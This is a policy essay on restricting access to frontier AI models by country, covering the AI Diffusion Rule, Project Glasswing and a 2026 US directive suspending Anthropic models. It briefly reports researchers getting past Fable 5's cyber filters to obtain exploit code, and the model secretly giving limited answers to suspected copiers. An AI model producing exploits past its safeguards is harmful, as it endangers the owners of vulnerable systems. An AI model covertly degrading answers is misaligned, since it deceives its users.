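Nobody can measure the 1 in 10,000 chance with any confidence either. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives, and both people would refuse. With so little evidence, the laboratory will probably get the functions if the company has to show that they are dangerous, but probably not if the laboratory has to show that they are safe.

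The people who decide also tend to bear different losses from the people who go without. Nearly all of the 200 tuberculosis patients live in the ministry's country, while most victims of the epidemic would live elsewhere. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals. An attack traced to its model would badly damage OpenAI's reputation, but few people would ever hear about patients who died because a laboratory lacked a tool.

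Older technology companies have already made judgements of this kind about whole regions. The UN Development Programme's *Closing the AI equity gap* (2025) describes payment services that hold back money from places they class as high-risk, which can leave a small firm unable to pay its staff. Businesses in some countries wait longer for a listing on Google Maps because Google can't easily check their addresses or read their documents. The supplier's difficulty in checking people became part of the reason they were considered a risk. An AI supplier could similarly give a country with poor identity records a low capability tier, even if its scientists were careful.

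UNDP adds that early users, mostly in richer countries, have shaped AI filters by reporting what they found harmful, and that later users can't appeal. It gives no figures for how often these filters block harmless content. The company could allow appeals without giving the laboratory control over the decision. It could publish its reasons and how much weight it gave to lost benefits, and let the laboratory's director correct the facts, for instance by showing how the staff store their samples and who can log in.

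## What happened when access to models was restricted by country

The laboratory's director could appeal to the company, but an order from the company's own government would leave neither much choice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to let any foreign person use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and the department lifted the order after 18 days.

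An earlier American plan to sort countries into groups would not have restricted the use of hosted models, a difference that matters a great deal to a country that rents its AI from abroad. The government abandoned the plan before any company had to comply.

### Chips, weights and access

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to the law firm Covington (2025). The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely. Macau and 23 countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. All other countries could buy chips up to a national cap.

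The top group included no poorer countries, but it also excluded Switzerland, Austria and Singapore. Poorer countries made up more than half of those under embargo. Because of an arms embargo unrelated to AI, a hospital in the Democratic Republic of Congo faced the same presumption of refusal as a company in Beijing.

The cap would hardly have affected most other poorer countries. It allowed each country roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, or up to twice as many if its government gave the United States suitable security assurances. Each buyer could also import about 1,700 of these chips a year that didn't count toward the cap. Even Kimi K3, the very large Chinese open-weight model, needs only about 64 specialized chips to run. The cap would have limited a Gulf state planning enormous data centers far more than the health ministry.

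Under the rule, exporters would also need a licence for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). American and allied companies could still deploy their own models in most countries, and open weights were exempt.

Neither control stopped a nurse from using a hosted model over the internet. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The June 2026 directive departed from that advice.

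| What the government controls | American example | Effect on the health ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | A large domestic data center is harder to build, but hosted services continue |
| Closed model weights | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | The ministry can't freely obtain a copy of the strongest closed models, but can use them online |
| Use of a hosted model | Directive to Anthropic, 2026 | The service can stop the same day |

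On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement, and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Because companies never had to comply, the rule provides no evidence on whether caps on chips slow a country's use of AI or send its buyers to China.

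### Project Glasswing

The next restriction came from a company, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it considered the model's ability to find software flaws too risky. Selected organizations could use it for defence through Project Glasswing. ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic named 12 launch partners and admitted more than 40 other organizations. None of the named partners was Indian, and no Indian bank or government agency had access.

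India had good reason to worry, since its national payment system alone handles more than 18 billion transactions a month. The finance minister called in the heads of the banks, and the national cybersecurity agency told organizations to install critical updates within 24 hours of their release. The information technology ministry began asking Anthropic for access.

India got some access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries were due to join the project from 2 June, once they met its security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a press report that names 14 of the countries, and India is the only poorer one. According to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), fewer than ten Indian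 organizations had access, and the country's big IT services companies were not among them.

Anthropic selected individual organizations, but its criteria still favoured some countries. It looked for software whose failure would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The health ministry's country has only 20 million people, so its patient-records system would probably not qualify, even if a break-in exposed every citizen's medical history.

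The list was also hard to enforce. ThePrint cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorized users got access to the model through an outside vendor on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it had found no sign that their access affected its own systems.

### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong filters against cyber misuse, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer filters.

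The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either version anywhere, including in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models kept working.

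The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it then found that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company wanted its product back on sale, so its account is not neutral, but the department's letter gave no details of the danger to compare it with.

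The legal basis was new too. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. One of the provisions the department relied on concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and there was no precedent for applying it to all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Congress was already considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that its existing authority to do so was unclear.

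On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A trusted partner is an organization or country that a government or company approves for access to a restricted model. Here the partners were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small vetted group. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

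The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| User | 9 June | 12 June | 26 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public, in the US and abroad | Fable 5 | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| Approved American organizations | Fable 5; Mythos 5 for some | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both models |
| Glasswing partners abroad | Fable 5; Mythos 5 unclear | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5; still waiting for Mythos 5 |

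The table leaves out the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the directive did not affect its other models, so the organizations abroad that joined in early June may have kept access to it, but the company did not specifically say so.

### Who lost access, and who got it back

The directive isn't evidence of a policy aimed at poorer countries. A bank in Zurich and everyone in the United States lost Fable 5 at the same moment as a clinic in Zambia. America's closest allies were also waiting for the stronger model, Mythos. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European governments clamouring for it in early July, when only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate it. The directive does show that a government can stop the supply of a hosted model within hours, even when the supplier promised ten days earlier to share a similar one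 more widely.

The directive did not affect users of weaker models. If the ministry's nurses had been using one of Anthropic's cheaper models, they would have noticed no change, while programmers who relied on Fable 5 would have had to go back to an older model. Governments have less reason to interfere with a weaker model, which is an advantage, but the ministry can get that advantage simply by choosing such a model for its clinics.

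Fable 5 also came back slightly more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company tells users when this happens and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In effect, the restriction now depended on the task instead of the user's nationality. The ministry's programmers would lose a little help with some tasks, as programmers in Boston would.

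Anthropic apologized on 11 June because Fable 5 had been giving limited answers to people suspected of trying to copy the company's technology, without telling them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. A team adapting a model to a neglected language might worry about triggering a rule like that, since some ways of training a small model on a large one's answers look much like copying.

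Accounts conflict on whether US controls still blocked India's access to Mythos 5 after 30 June. Anthropic said the controls on both models were gone, but it was still working with the US government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported a few days later that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5 and that India was still asking for it. Whether the obstacle was a legal control or an informal veto, India still lacked access to the model.

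Since then, outsiders have found it harder to tell what the rules are. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. Winter-Levy wrote in late October that the government had removed its restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI. The June measures have therefore formally ended, but their removal doesn't show a government in Dhaka or Accra whether or how it could qualify for the next restricted model.

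### China's offer

On 17 June, while both Anthropic models were still unavailable, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global organization for AI cooperation and invited every country to join. Meanwhile, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, were discussing access to American models for "trusted partners". *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this selective access with China's cheap or free models.

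A month later in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes this as a competitive move and criticizes both Beijing and Washington for concentrating on who may have AI models and neglecting what the models do. The timing helped China make its case, but the directive did not create the plan, since Wang spoke of speeding up something already under way.

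A Chinese supplier could also face restrictions from its own government. For example, Beijing could require Chinese companies to get a licence before installing certain models abroad, but exempt online use and weights that were already public.

Such a rule would do almost the reverse of the American directive. The health ministry could keep using a Chinese model online, and could keep any Chinese weights it had already downloaded. But a Chinese company would need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model in a data center in the ministry's own country, which is the arrangement a government would choose if it wanted to keep its data there.

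Switching from an American supplier to a Chinese one would therefore change which government could interrupt the ministry's supply, and perhaps how, but would not make the supply secure.

### Did restriction send customers to China?

Critics of the June measures predicted that customers would leave. RANE warned within days that the restrictions could help Chinese companies win foreign sales, and the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Washington was damaging trust in US technology. Both claims are plausible, but they were made in the same month as the measures and are not evidence that customers left.

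Gupta's article comes closer, reporting that Indian companies were increasingly evaluating open-weight Chinese models, such as Qwen and GLM-5.2, which can run on computers in India. India is Anthropic's second-largest market by industry estimates, so even a small shift would matter. But companies may not adopt the models they evaluate, and some might have tried these anyway, because the consultant Gupta quotes also stresses that they are much cheaper to run and easier to modify.

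The Indian government was more cautious. It kept asking for Mythos 5 while its information technology ministry tested critical software with other models, which the ministry judged 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos 5. The ministry also sped up work on Indian models. Gupta doesn't say whether any of the substitutes were Chinese.

This kind of hedging makes sense. Suppose another interruption would cost the health ministry $1 million, and keeping an open-weight fallback ready costs $50,000 a year. The fallback is worthwhile if the annual chance of an interruption is above 5 percent. Changing suppliers would cost $900,000, using the earlier figures for rebuilding links and retraining nurses. At a 5 percent risk, the ministry would need 18 years to recover that cost, even if the new supplier never failed. A short restriction is therefore more likely to make careful customers keep a second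 model than leave.

Customers who do leave may stay away. Gupta reports that to return, companies would have to repeat their performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. A supplier could lose some customers for years after a restriction of a few weeks, particularly if several restrictions convinced them that the risk was closer to 30 percent than to 5 percent.

The evidence that African developers use Chinese models is stronger than the evidence that American restrictions are the reason. Munga reports that developers have shared more than 150,000 modified versions, or derivatives, of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, compared with 83,000 of Google's. These are worldwide totals, so they don't show how many African developers chose Qwen. They also don't measure use, since some derivatives may have many users and others none.

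The totals also leave out closed models. Developers can't download GPT or Claude and publish a modified copy, so a Nairobi company that uses Claude all day adds nothing to the American total. The derivatives had also accumulated over years, so an 18-day interruption in June can explain very few of them.

Uganda's Sunflower is better evidence about motives, though it is only one case. Its developers chose Qwen 3 in 2025, so the American restrictions on Claude can't have caused that choice. Their later move to Google's Gemma, an American model, was also under way before the restrictions. The article that Munga cites for it appeared on 8 June 2026, four days before the directive.

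Price alone can't explain that decision either. Both models are free to download, and Gemma could handle speech as well as being cheaper to run. The developers could consider these two models only because their weights are open, since they needed to retrain a model on Ugandan languages and run it themselves. The Ugandan case fits well with Munga's conclusion that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer rather than because they are Chinese, and might choose American models if American companies offered something comparable.

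A better test of the critics' prediction would compare each country's spending on Chinese and American models before and after June. Even that would be hard to interpret because Fable 5 went offline in every country, which left no comparison group of customers who still had it.

### When restriction buys time

A restriction keeps an ability from attackers only until they can get something similar elsewhere. If the restriction lasts *R* months and rivals need *G* months to catch up, the delay it causes is at most

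D = min(R, G)

In early June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. If that is right, a two-year restriction would delay attackers by at most a year. In the second year, it would mainly lead law-abiding customers to switch to rivals.

The rivals had not caught up by July, when Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was ahead of the best earlier open-weight model, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A separate British analysis, described in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that open-weight models had moved closer to closed ones on cyber tasks during the year. So withholding Mythos still delayed some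 attackers in the summer of 2026, but the supplier could not count on that delay lasting long.

The gap also depends on the task. A model that is far behind at cyberattacks may still be good at summarizing patient records or translating clinic leaflets, so ordinary customers can switch long before attackers can find an equally dangerous tool. Blocking a whole general-purpose model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, gives those customers a reason to leave, and it adds little security if weaker models can already do what worried the government. Restricting only the most dangerous functions delays attackers just as long and loses fewer customers.

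Someone also has to use the time to repair software. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by early June, but Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the slow part. A country outside the programme benefits only if the repairs are installed on its computers.

Winter-Levy describes a future, "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap or open ones. The United States would then have the means and the motive to restrict access much more aggressively than it did in June. Few customers would switch suppliers, because no rival would sell anything comparable. Restriction would gain the most time under these conditions, but it would also do the most harm to a poorer country that was not on the approved list and had nothing Washington needed in exchange for a place on it.
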